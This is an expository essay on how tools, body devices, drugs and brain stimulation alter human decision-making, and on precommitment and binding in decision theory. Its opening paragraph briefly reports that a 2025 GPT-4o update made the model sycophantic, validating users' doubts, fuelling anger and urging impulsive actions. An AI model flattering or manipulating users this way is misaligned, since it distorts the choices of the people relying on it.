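In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the new version had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Anyone who consulted ChatGPT about a quarrel that week got advice from a different procedure than the week before, although the product had the same name. The problem was noticed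 quickly because it was conspicuous. A small change in how a model weighs risk against reward would be much harder for users to notice from one conversation at a time.

A tool can also get worse without an update if the world it describes changes. Staff may recognise a single absurd risk score, but in the sepsis case Sánchez describes, nobody noticed in routine use that the scores no longer matched patients' real risks.

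In Clark's version of the extended mind, the person is the central and most active part of the system. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* questions whether this has to be so, and suggests that online systems can reverse the arrangement by making people parts of a machine's thinking. Whether or not this is right, a supplier with millions of users can change all their decision procedures at once, which the maker of a notebook can't do.

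Users can partly protect themselves from changes to their tools. A Go player can keep a copy of KataGo on a home computer, and it will evaluate positions the same way until the player replaces it. Someone who relies on an online service could save twenty past decisions and resubmit them after each update to see whether the recommendations have changed. Ruth could do this in an evening, as long as the supplier tells her when it updates the service.

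## How changes to the senses, the body and the brain affect choice

Ruth can check her phone's advice against old decisions, and she can leave the phone at home. A change to one's own body is harder to check or set aside. A wearable device, an implant or a drug can affect any part of a decision, from the information a person receives to the value they put on an outcome. Devices that add to the senses or to movement can change what people notice and what they can do, but the studies of them have not shown that anyone's rule for choosing changed. Drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain do affect how people choose, often in unwanted ways.

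### A sense of north

Sensory substitution supplies the information of a missing sense through one that still works. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues reported that blind people could learn to recognise and locate objects from visual information delivered as touch. Some researchers object that this doesn't really replace sight, and compare the skill to reading. Sensory addition, or augmentation, supplies information that no human sense provides.

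In *Beyond sensory substitution*, Nagel, Carl and colleagues tried to create a new sense of this kind with a belt called feelSpace. It contains a compass and a ring of vibrating pads, and whichever pad points north buzzes constantly. A wearer facing north feels the buzz at the front, and it moves to the left hip when they turn east. Udo Wächter wore an early version for six weeks in 2004. He found it "slightly strange at first" but great on a bicycle, according to Graphic Online's *Mixed Feelings*.

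*Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) reports the fullest test. Nine young adults wore the belt whenever they were awake for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day navigating outdoors. Five others did the same training without a belt.

The wearers relied more and more on the buzz to navigate, while the people without belts used landmarks and, in most cases, city maps. Eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new sense of space, and none of the people without belts did. "Space is getting wider and deeper," one wearer reported in the sixth week. Everyone knew whether they had a belt, though, and the wearers may have expected to feel something new.

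The brain measures are harder to interpret. On the first night after the training began, the wearers had more REM sleep, the stage that includes most vivid dreaming. This fits other evidence that people have more REM sleep when they are learning a skill. But brain activity at 12 to 16 cycles a second during sleep fell, although König and colleagues had predicted that it would rise. Brain scans after the seven weeks showed less activity in areas that plan movement, but the change did not differ significantly between wearers and non-wearers, so it could be a result of doing the same task a second time. The wearers also had less activity than the non-wearers in the right hippocampus, which helps people remember places. König and colleagues suggest that this reflects the switch away from landmarks, but the difference is an average over the scans before and after training, so some of it may have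 existed before the training.

The wearers also did not clearly get better at finding their way. In one test, people walked a winding route of about 20 metres while memorising numbers, then tried to return to the start. Before training, the belt seemed to make both groups worse. Afterwards it seemed to help the wearers, but the differences were not statistically significant. König and colleagues note that over such a short distance, the balance organs of the inner ear may have provided all the information people needed.

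König and colleagues tested people with the belt switched off as well as on, and found no significant change in how well the wearers managed without it. With only 14 people, the test could easily have missed a change. Only two statements in a weekly questionnaire covered what happened when the wearers took the belt off. They were that the wearers' sense of orientation got worse without the belt, and that they could still feel it vibrating. Agreement with the groups of statements that included these two rose over the weeks, which hints at some dependence, but the researchers don't report the two separately or say how long any after-effect lasted.

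Later work is more favourable. *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* reports that trained wearers who explored a virtual town with the belt learned more about its layout and about compass directions, though results varied widely between people. Blind users may have more to gain. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* describes two blind people who felt more secure taking a shortcut across an open space when wearing the belt.

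That shortcut is the most interesting result for studying decisions. If a belt gave Ruth the confidence to cross the park on foot, and she valued the walk at 6 and the train at 4, she would walk instead of taking the train. Her values and her rule would be the same, but she would have one more option. Similarly, Licklider found that the labour of plotting data had determined which problems he took on. None of the belt studies measured how people weigh options against each other, so they provide no evidence that a sense of north changes a choice rule.

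### An extra thumb

The Third Thumb is a robotic finger that straps on beside the little finger of the right hand. The wearer controls it with pressure sensors under the big toes, as *Evaluating initial usability of a hand augmentation device* explains. Pressing with the left toe swings the thumb sideways, and pressing with the right toe bends it. In the experiments reported in *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control*, a given pressure always put the thumb in the same position, so that wearers could learn how hard to press for each movement.

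Some changes in the control of the natural hand appear within minutes. *Emerging of new bioartificial corticospinal motor synergies using a robotic additional thumb* tested a different device, the Soft Sixth Finger, which was designed for patients with weak hands. Healthy volunteers practised with it for a few minutes and then imagined grasping various objects, with and without the extra finger. As they did this, the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, and measured the signals that reached the hand and forearm. The pattern of signals was different when the volunteers wore the device. The researchers suggest that the brain may have begun to include the extra finger in its model of the body, but this is a guess. A person who imagines gripping a jar with six fingers is imagining a different movement, and might send different signals to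 the muscles for that reason alone.

An extra thumb changes how a person carries out an action. It may also add options, since someone who can hold a cup and unscrew a bottle with one hand has the other free. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* cites evidence that people prefer three hands to two for demanding tasks, and mentions a surgeon working without an assistant as a possible use. But the experiments concern how people move and what they feel they control, and have not shown that an extra limb makes anyone more patient, more cautious or better at comparing options.

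### Speaking through an implant

A brain-computer interface records brain activity with electrodes and uses software to convert it into words or cursor movements, so the signals don't have to pass through the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. He is paralysed and his speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, the software estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he is attempting, and a language model converts these estimates into the most likely words.

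In just under two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, wrote emails, browsed the internet and kept a full-time job. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment.

After each sentence he could rate how closely it matched what he had tried to say.

| His rating | Share of sentences |
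|---|---|
| Correct straight away | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | about 8% |

That last row amounts to about 14,000 sentences. Because the software looks for likely words, its mistakes can be fluent. For example, he rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. A listener couldn't tell which part he had not meant, so his checking and editing of the text matters as much as the decoding. Without it, the software would in effect choose some of his words.

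When he could use the system as he liked, he stopped voicing his attempted speech and mouthed it silently instead, which he found less tiring. In formal tests, voiced attempts were more than 99 per cent accurate at about 31 words a minute, and silent attempts were 96.5 per cent accurate at about 50, which works out at roughly 30 and 48 correct words a minute. He accepted more mistakes in return for speed and comfort. That is a sensible decision about the device, but it doesn't show whether the device changed how he decides.

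Other implants have had similar uses. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used an implant at home for about seven years, and another who controlled computer programs with six spoken commands for three months without recalibrating it. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person with its implant had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself.

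These all measure control: how long people used a device, and how quickly and accurately it carried out what they intended. They don't compare the user's choices before and after the implant, such as choices between a safe payment and a risky one. The benefit is still enormous for somebody who can choose but can't act on the choice, though it may not last. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) lists the loss of functions that users have come to depend on among the harms to track. It also finds that the safety studies are small, follow patients for too short a time, and sometimes include the same patients.

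### Stimulants and the knapsack

Students and office workers who take stimulants without a prescription hope to improve the thinking itself. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested three of the drugs on a puzzle known as the knapsack problem. The player has a bag that can hold a limited weight, and must choose the items that give the highest total value without exceeding the limit. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms:

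| Item | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 kg | 22 | 4.4 |
| C | 5 kg | 21 | 4.2 |
| D | 3 kg | 9 | 3.0 |

The best choice is B and C, which together weigh exactly 10 kilograms and are worth 43. The obvious method is to start with the item that has the most value per kilogram, then keep adding the next best that fits. A player who does this takes A and then D, for a total of 39, because neither B nor C fits once A is in. To reach 43, the player has to leave out A. With four items, a player can easily try all 16 combinations, but the experiment used 10 or 12 items, and 12 items allow 4,096.

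Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 came in four times, at least a week apart. Each time they swallowed a capsule of methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, in an order that varied from person to person. The capsules looked identical, and neither the participants nor the staff knew which was which. Ninety minutes later the participants tried eight knapsack problems, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

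On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved about six more items in or out of the bag per attempt, and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil had smaller effects on effort that could have been due to chance. Despite the extra work, people were no more likely to find the best answer, which they found about half the time overall, and the value of their bags fell slightly.

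Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the average gain in value per move. In the small example, a player who packs B and C straight away gains 43 in two moves, or 21.5 a move. A player who packs A and D, takes both out and then packs B and C ends up with the same bag after six moves, a gain of about 7 a move. Quality fell on all three drugs. People's first full bag also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they searched less systematically.

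People who were most efficient on the placebo tended to end up below average on the drugs, and the least efficient tended to end up above it. Luck doesn't easily explain this, because if the best performers on the placebo had only been lucky, they should have moved back towards the average on the drugs, not below it.

In this experiment, the drugs changed people's procedure but not the criterion. They changed how long people kept going and how methodically they searched. They could not alter which bag was best, because the item values were printed on the screen. However, each person took each drug only once, at a dose towards the high end of medical practice, and none had used psychiatric drugs before. Regular users may respond differently, as may people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, for whom doctors prescribe some of these drugs.

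A person on a stimulant may find it hard to notice that it isn't helping. The volunteers in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* did no better on tests of thinking after taking the drug, but reported greater well-being. Many had scored close to the maximum, so the tests left little room for improvement. Electrical stimulation through the scalp can also have mixed effects. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn a number task but made them less able to do it automatically, while stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

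### Dopamine drugs and gambling

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and the pursuit of rewards. Patients take levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which imitate it. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call an impulse-control disorder.

Researchers have reported rates of impulse control behaviours in Parkinson's patients from 3.5 to 58.3 per cent, according to *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. Much of that range comes from differences in what studies count. Some include milder behaviour that falls short of a disorder. Some count the people affected at one moment, and others count everyone affected over several years. If a different ten patients in a hundred have a disorder each year, the rate is 10 per cent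 at any moment and 50 per cent over five years.

The figures below come from five studies of Parkinson's disease: *Assessing impulse control behaviors in early Parkinson's disease* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2023); *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study; *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, which reports the ICARUS study; *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey; and *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018).

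| Study | What it counted | Patients | People without Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Impulsive behaviour, before any treatment | 20.7% | 19.5% |
| Spanish study | Disorders at one time | 12.7% | 1.6% |
| ICARUS | Disorders and related behaviour, at several times over two years | 26.5–29.3% | not compared |
| European survey | At least one impulsive behaviour | about 45% | not compared |
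| Corvol and colleagues | New disorders over five years | about 46% | not compared |

Untreated patients in the first row hardly differed from healthy people, which suggests that the disease alone doesn't cause impulse control disorders. The evidence that agonists contribute is strong. Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*. Those who had ever taken an agonist were about four times as likely to have a disorder, though the true ratio could be from about 2 to 10. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders, and levodopa had no comparably strong link. Patients weren't randomly assigned to drugs, and younger patients are more prone to these disorders whatever they take. But a difference in age can't explain why the disorders gradually cleared up after patients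 stopped taking agonists.

*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) reviews the likely mechanism. Dopamine drugs seem to make people more sensitive to the possible benefits of a choice and less sensitive to its possible drawbacks. Such a drug could lead Ruth to drive by changing how she values the outcomes, without changing her credence in a jam. A job in which lateness mattered less would have the same effect.

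That change has two possible explanations. Ruth may really mind lateness less, in which case she will sit in the traffic fairly calmly. Or she may hate being in the jam as much as ever, and the drug has merely weakened the thought of it beforehand, so her choices no longer serve her own values. Counting the patients who gamble can't show which explanation is right, and the answer may well differ between patients.

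### Stimulation and the time taken to choose

When drugs no longer control the symptoms of Parkinson's disease well, surgeons can implant electrodes deep in the brain to deliver more than 100 electrical pulses a second. They usually target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that appears to hold back actions while a person is still deciding.

Psychologists often describe a decision as collecting evidence until it reaches a threshold. For example, a person might judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right from a series of glimpses, each correct 60 per cent of the time. The person chooses a direction once it leads by a fixed number of glimpses.

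| Lead required | Average number of glimpses | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 69% |
| 4 | 13 | 84% |

A careful person raises the threshold when the dots are hard to read. Herz and colleagues report that patients are less able to do this while the stimulator is on. In one experiment, the stimulator fired in short bursts so that researchers could compare trials in the same session. Only bursts between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared stopped patients from slowing down on difficult trials.

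The same thing happens when people choose between rewards. *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* describes experiments by the neuroscientist Michael Frank and his colleagues in which patients chose between options that were rewarded, for example, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Healthy older people and patients with their stimulators off took longer over such close choices than over easy ones, but patients with their stimulators on made the close choices faster.

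Scherrer, Smith and colleagues (2020) found in *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that, in most studies, gambling and compulsive shopping become less common after surgery. This is probably because patients whose movement improves can take less dopamine medication. Herz and colleagues argue that the two treatments affect different kinds of impulsiveness. Dopamine drugs change how heavily patients weigh benefits and drawbacks, whereas stimulation shortens deliberation, so a patient might get up from a chair too quickly despite poor balance.

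Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016), in *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, support that division. They found that stimulation did not change 40 patients' choices between sooner and later rewards. But Seymour, Barbe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus modulates sensitivity to decision outcome*, tested 22 patients with stimulation on and off, and found that it changed how strongly they responded to the value of outcomes. The effect on haste, at least, also occurs outside Parkinson's disease. Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016), in *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, found that stimulation led patients with that disorder to decide on less evidence.

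Electrical stimulation of the brain can change when a person stops thinking and decides. Of all the changes people can make to their bodies, this comes closest to changing a choice rule, because when to stop thinking is part of how a person chooses. It is also among the easiest to undo, since the effect can come and go with a burst of current. It is less clear whether it counts as a change to choice or to execution. Herz and colleagues doubt that the two can be separated, because the brain areas that weigh options also prepare movements. They give the example of a fox that decides and moves at the same time as it stalks a hare.

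### Whether the choices were the patient's own

The man with the speech implant could tell whether each sentence was his own by comparing the words on the screen with the words he had intended. A patient whose valuation has shifted has no similar way to check a new bet, because it looks like a good one to them.

Such patients could explain their gambling in ways that point to different changes. Someone who says "I knew it was a mistake and couldn't stop" is describing akrasia, a failure to act on aims they still hold. Someone who says "it seemed worth the money" is describing a new valuation. A third might say that they had always wanted to gamble and the drug removed their inhibitions. The rates in the table don't distinguish between these cases, but the Spanish study gives some support to the third, since the patients who developed problems more often had a history of impulse-control disorders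 or an impulsive personality before they fell ill.

Asking again after treatment has ended doesn't settle the matter. A former patient who says "that wasn't me" is judging by values that have changed back, and any lasting change of values raises the problem of which of the two selves should have the final say. The later answer at least comes from someone who has experienced both states and knows the harm the gambling did.

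Patients can also disown a choice more easily once they are off the drug, but coming off it may be difficult. In the European survey, 9.4 per cent of patients reported compulsive use of the Parkinson's medication itself, one of the impulsive behaviours it covered. Doctors can reverse most of these changes by lowering the dose, but a patient who uses the medication compulsively has to agree to this using the same valuation that makes another dose attractive.

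## How people bind their future choices

Binding means fixing a future choice in advance. The classic case is Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song but feared it would lure him into danger. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to resist any attempt he made to get free. Dopamine drugs can cause compulsive gambling, so a Parkinson's patient might do better to guard against it before starting one, for example by giving a relative control of the bank account.

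Odysseus and the patient both expect something to distort their judgement. Other people bind themselves simply because they have noticed that plans they like in advance stop appealing to them when the time comes to act.

### Why people abandon their own plans

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who makes the best possible spending plan will generally not keep to it if free to reconsider, even when nothing unexpected happens. This is because how much people value a pleasure depends on how far off it is. Someone might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, which is as good a reason in March as in August. But if he also values the champagne less because it is months away, he will value it more as the date approaches.

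The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that many people would take $100 now over $200 in three years, but virtually everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. A review of his book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his comment that the second choice is the same as the first, seen from six years further away. Someone who answers this way is present-biased and will drop the plan to wait once the smaller sum is within reach.

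Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. In its simplest form, it divides a reward by a number that grows steadily with the delay:

value now = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × delay in years)

A higher *k* means a more impatient person. Exponential discounting instead multiplies the reward by the same fraction for every year of delay. The table uses a *k* of 1 and a yearly fraction of 0.7.

| Time until the $100 is due | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $200 three years later | Exponential: $100 | Exponential: $200 three years later |
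|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 14.3 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| Two years | 33.3 | 33.3 | 49.0 | 33.6 |
| None | 100.0 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 68.6 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers the $200 until two years before the $100 is due, and then prefers the $100. The exponential discounter prefers the $100 throughout. Each passing year raises the value of both rewards in the same proportion, so the $200 is always worth 2 × 0.7³, or 0.686, times as much as the $100. A more patient exponential discounter, with a yearly fraction of 0.9, would always prefer the $200, by a ratio of 1.46. However impatient exponential discounters are, the passage of time alone doesn't change their preferences. Strotz proved that when people discount by distance in time, only a constant rate keeps their plans consistent.

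Ainslie, in *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, compares a smaller, earlier reward to a building that hides a taller one behind it as you approach. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people answer both of his money questions in one sitting and are not asked again six years later. *Four Days Later in Cincinnati* (2012) reports studies that tested whether people changed their minds over time. People were as likely to shift towards the later reward as towards the earlier one.

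People may give in because a temptation is close, but there are other explanations. The novelist John Cheever preferred abstinence in the early morning, wanted a drink as noon approached, and afterwards felt like a temperance worker again. He may have chosen the drink over an evening's work because it was closer, or because the sight of a bottle set off a craving, a rival account that Ainslie discusses. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer explain the experiments without any change of preference. In their account, a person may want cake out of the house because resisting it is unpleasant, even if they would have resisted it. Plans can also fail for reasons other than delay. Shefrin (2025) notes that people decide which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

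All of these accounts give people some reason to bind themselves. Strotz said that someone who foresees their own change of mind can either precommit, by removing options or attaching a penalty to them, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. For example, a drinker who knows he won't stop at one glass can give up the idea of having one and stay at home. Strotz took his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant losing interest he could have used. According to *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Alfred Marshall had noticed long before that poor people preferred to buy coal and alcohol in small amounts, at a higher price, rather than keep a stock at home.

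Strotz also suspected that most people are born discounting the near future steeply and that their parents train them out of it. He thought this training changed some people's tastes, while others only learned to behave consistently and still binged occasionally. It is similarly unclear whether the trials that teach children patience change their tastes or only their behavior.

### An extra option or a stronger will

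In *Binding and Its Consequences*, the philosopher Meacham (2010) distinguishes two senses of being able to bind oneself. One is having an extra option now that leads directly to the outcome of a whole plan, as Odysseus did with the ropes. The other is having the willpower to make a plan and then invariably carry it out.

Suppose Ruth resolves on Sunday to take the train all week. On Monday it is cold and the car is warm, so driving is worth 5 to her and the train is worth 4. If she has promised to pay a friend a sum worth 3 to her whenever she drives, driving is now worth only 2, and she takes the train by the same expected-utility rule as before. The promise has changed her situation but not her decision procedure. But if she made no promise and takes the train because she resolved to, she is choosing an option worth 4 over one worth 5. Under her old rule she would have driven, so she must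 be using a different procedure.

Meacham makes a related point about people who follow standard decision theory, by which he means maximising causal or evidential expected utility. Such people can benefit from extra options but not from willpower. They don't need willpower to carry out a plan that agrees with the theory, and they can't carry out a plan that departs from it while still following the theory.

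Participants in an online argument about decision theory disagreed about whether binding counts as self-modification. One argued that people who want to refuse certain deals can just refuse, without changing themselves. Another objected that some smokers can't just resolve to stop, and that a smoker who has to prevent their future self from smoking has changed. The first agreed that quitting is a change, but pointed out that someone who is already disposed not to negotiate has nothing to modify.

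Ruth's example suggests how to divide these cases. A smoker who gives the cigarettes to a neighbour has changed what is within reach, while one who comes to leave an open packet alone has changed their procedure, assuming they still want a cigarette as much as before. The person who never negotiates hasn't changed anything. The smoker and the neighbour form a new decision-making system, as Ruth and her phone did, but it lasts only as long as the neighbour cooperates.

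### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

Economists have tested extra options by offering them to randomly chosen people. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a bank in the Philippines offered some of its customers an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so a person who never expected to be tempted had no reason to want it. Of the 710 customers offered the account, 28 per cent opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. Women whose answers about sooner and later payments showed the reversal in Ainslie's example were more likely to sign up.

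Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines something harsher in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. The smokers paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. Anyone who failed lost the money to charity. Only 11 per cent accepted, but the smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. If the offer made no difference to people who declined it, the whole effect came from those who accepted:

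effect on those who signed = 3 ÷ 0.11 = about 27 percentage points

The difference was still there in a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake any longer. Half a year without cigarettes may have weakened the smokers' craving or broken their habit. If so, a temporary change in their circumstances had a lasting effect on the smokers themselves.

An American trial shows that a deposit scheme can help fewer people quit smoking than a reward if few accept it. Halpern and colleagues (2015) offered some smokers a reward of up to $800 for quitting, and others a scheme in which $150 of the $800 was their own deposit. Ninety per cent of those offered the reward accepted it, compared with 13.7 per cent of those offered the deposit. After six months, 15.7 per cent of those offered the reward had quit, against 10.2 per cent of those offered the deposit. Yet among people who would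 have accepted either offer, the estimated quit rate was 13 percentage points higher with the deposit.

Strotz expected binding to be unpopular. He argued that people don't know what they will want or need, so they will pay to keep their options open. A saver with a locked account may need the money when a child falls ill. Other people may decline a locked account because they don't foresee giving in to the temptation to spend, and they are the ones who need it most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a gentler arrangement, in which an employer moves part of each month's pay into a retirement fund, starting in a month's time, and requires a month's notice to stop. The worker then decides while both the spending and the saving are still some way off.

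### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, specifies in advance what to do in a particular situation. Ruth might tell herself, "If it is raining when I open the front door, I will turn left for the station." She can still drive and faces no penalty if she does, so the plan can work only through its effect on her mind.

In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on whether people achieved their goals. A meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) found effects from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on whether the tests measured thinking, feeling or behaviour. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan would do better than 61 to 75 per cent of people without one. Plans worked better when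 they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal.

The last of these findings, that highly motivated people gain most, suggests that the plans mainly help people do what they still want to do. Someone who wants to exercise but forgets, or never finds the right moment, should benefit from a plan tied to a definite cue. Ruth has a different problem on her cold Monday, because at the front door she would rather drive. It is less clear that the plans help people act against a preference that has already reversed, so they are limited evidence about willpower.

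### Satan's apple

Binding can also be valuable to someone whose preferences never change. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may keep whatever she takes, but she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to Eve, and expulsion is worth −10. Satan makes his offers faster and faster, finishing them all in two minutes.

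Eve considers the first piece. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and might as well have the extra half an apple. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled, and again she gains half an apple. So she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, and she takes them all:

utility of taking every piece = (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9

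She would have had 0 if she had refused everything, and almost 1 if she had taken the first hundred pieces and stopped.

Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve could decide on all the pieces at once, she should pick some large finite number. No number is best, because one more piece is always better, but many are far better than taking everything. She could make the same choice if she could bind herself at the start. But if she must decide piece by piece, and believes that her choice now has no influence on her later ones, resolving to stop after a million pieces would not help. When Satan offers the next piece, she will still do better by taking it.

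Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do and wants the best for Eve, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Each adviser is right, but Eve is expelled if she follows all their advice. They write that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* defends causal decision theory in a similar way, comparing such cases to a tragedy of the commons in which one person's successive choices play the role of the community's members.

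Ordinary willpower wouldn't save Eve either. Suppose that after she resolves to stop, she has a one in ten million chance of giving in to each later offer, independently of the others. Over infinitely many offers, she is certain to give in infinitely often.

Nobody will ever face infinitely many offers, but Meacham also discusses a finite case. A man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city she has predicted he will go to. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so under causal decision theory he should turn round. The same thing happens as he nears Damascus. He spends four hours walking back and forth in the desert, tired and thirsty, then hurries to the closer city before nightfall to avoid a pack of jackals. If he could have bound himself at the start to go to one particular city, he would have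 spent those hours in a tavern instead.

Meacham rejects the idea that a theory is blameless whenever binding would have prevented the bad result. An Eve who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem, and saying that she would have been all right with those options only tells us about that other situation. Meacham points out that being omniscient would help her too, and nobody thinks that excuses a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

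He accepts that the theory would be excusable if no rule could do better without binding, but he says cohesive decision theory can. Under this rule, an agent should do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the outset, given her initial beliefs and values. Eve may therefore stop after a hundred pieces, even though the next would add to her total.

This seems right for Eve, but Meacham acknowledges that his rule has an awkward consequence. Suppose an alcoholic loves the atmosphere of the local bar and believes he will drink if he goes there. The best plan is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory prescribes going. If he followed Strotz's advice to choose among the plans one will actually follow, he would stay home. Meacham says that his rule needs no willpower because, like any decision theory, it only prescribes acts. But the alcoholic expects that he would go to the bar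 as prescribed and then drink anyway.

The apple case also challenges a common test of rationality. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person is glad to make, that leaves them with what they started with and less money. Philosophers usually treat vulnerability to money pumps as a sign of defective preferences. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable even though their preferences have no obvious defect. If binding and similar solutions fail, money-pump arguments are in doubt more generally.

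### Resolute choice and constrained maximisation

Eve would be safe if she could make a plan and keep to it because it was her plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice and argues that it can be rational even when breaking the plan would now serve the agent better. David Gauthier defended a similar idea about cooperation. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier held that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility. Someone with this disposition is called a constrained maximiser.

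The payoffs from the American students' prisoner's dilemma ($2 each if both cooperated, $1 each if both defected, and $3 for the defector and nothing for the cooperator if only one defected) can illustrate why the disposition might be profitable. Suppose half of all players are constrained maximisers, who cooperate only with people they take to be like themselves. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise both defect. When one meets an ordinary maximiser, who always defects, she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser and cooperates 10 per cent of the time.

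constrained maximiser = ½ × (0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $1) + ½ × (0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $0) = $1.35

ordinary maximiser = ½ × (0.1 × $3 + 0.9 × $1) + ½ × $1 = $1.10

The constrained maximisers do better because other people can recognise them. If they mistook ordinary maximisers for their own kind 40 per cent of the time, they would average $1.20 and the ordinary maximisers $1.40. So the argument depends on how well people can judge one another's dispositions. Most of the economics majors in that experiment kept their unenforceable promises to cooperate, which suggests that constrained maximisation is at least psychologically possible.

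Even if a disposition is profitable to have, acting on it may not be rational. Once the other player has irrevocably cooperated, for example, defecting pays an extra dollar. Gauthier and McClennen answer that rationality applies to ways of deliberating. On their view, a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves her concerns and acts on the result, even if another act would have served them better. In the terms used for Ruth, they would have the agent change her choice rule itself.

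### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which you benefit from intending to do something but not from doing it. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would arrive hours earlier.

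Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, when you would drink it, you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to intend something you expect not to do. Planning to form the intention at midnight and drop it in the morning doesn't help, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

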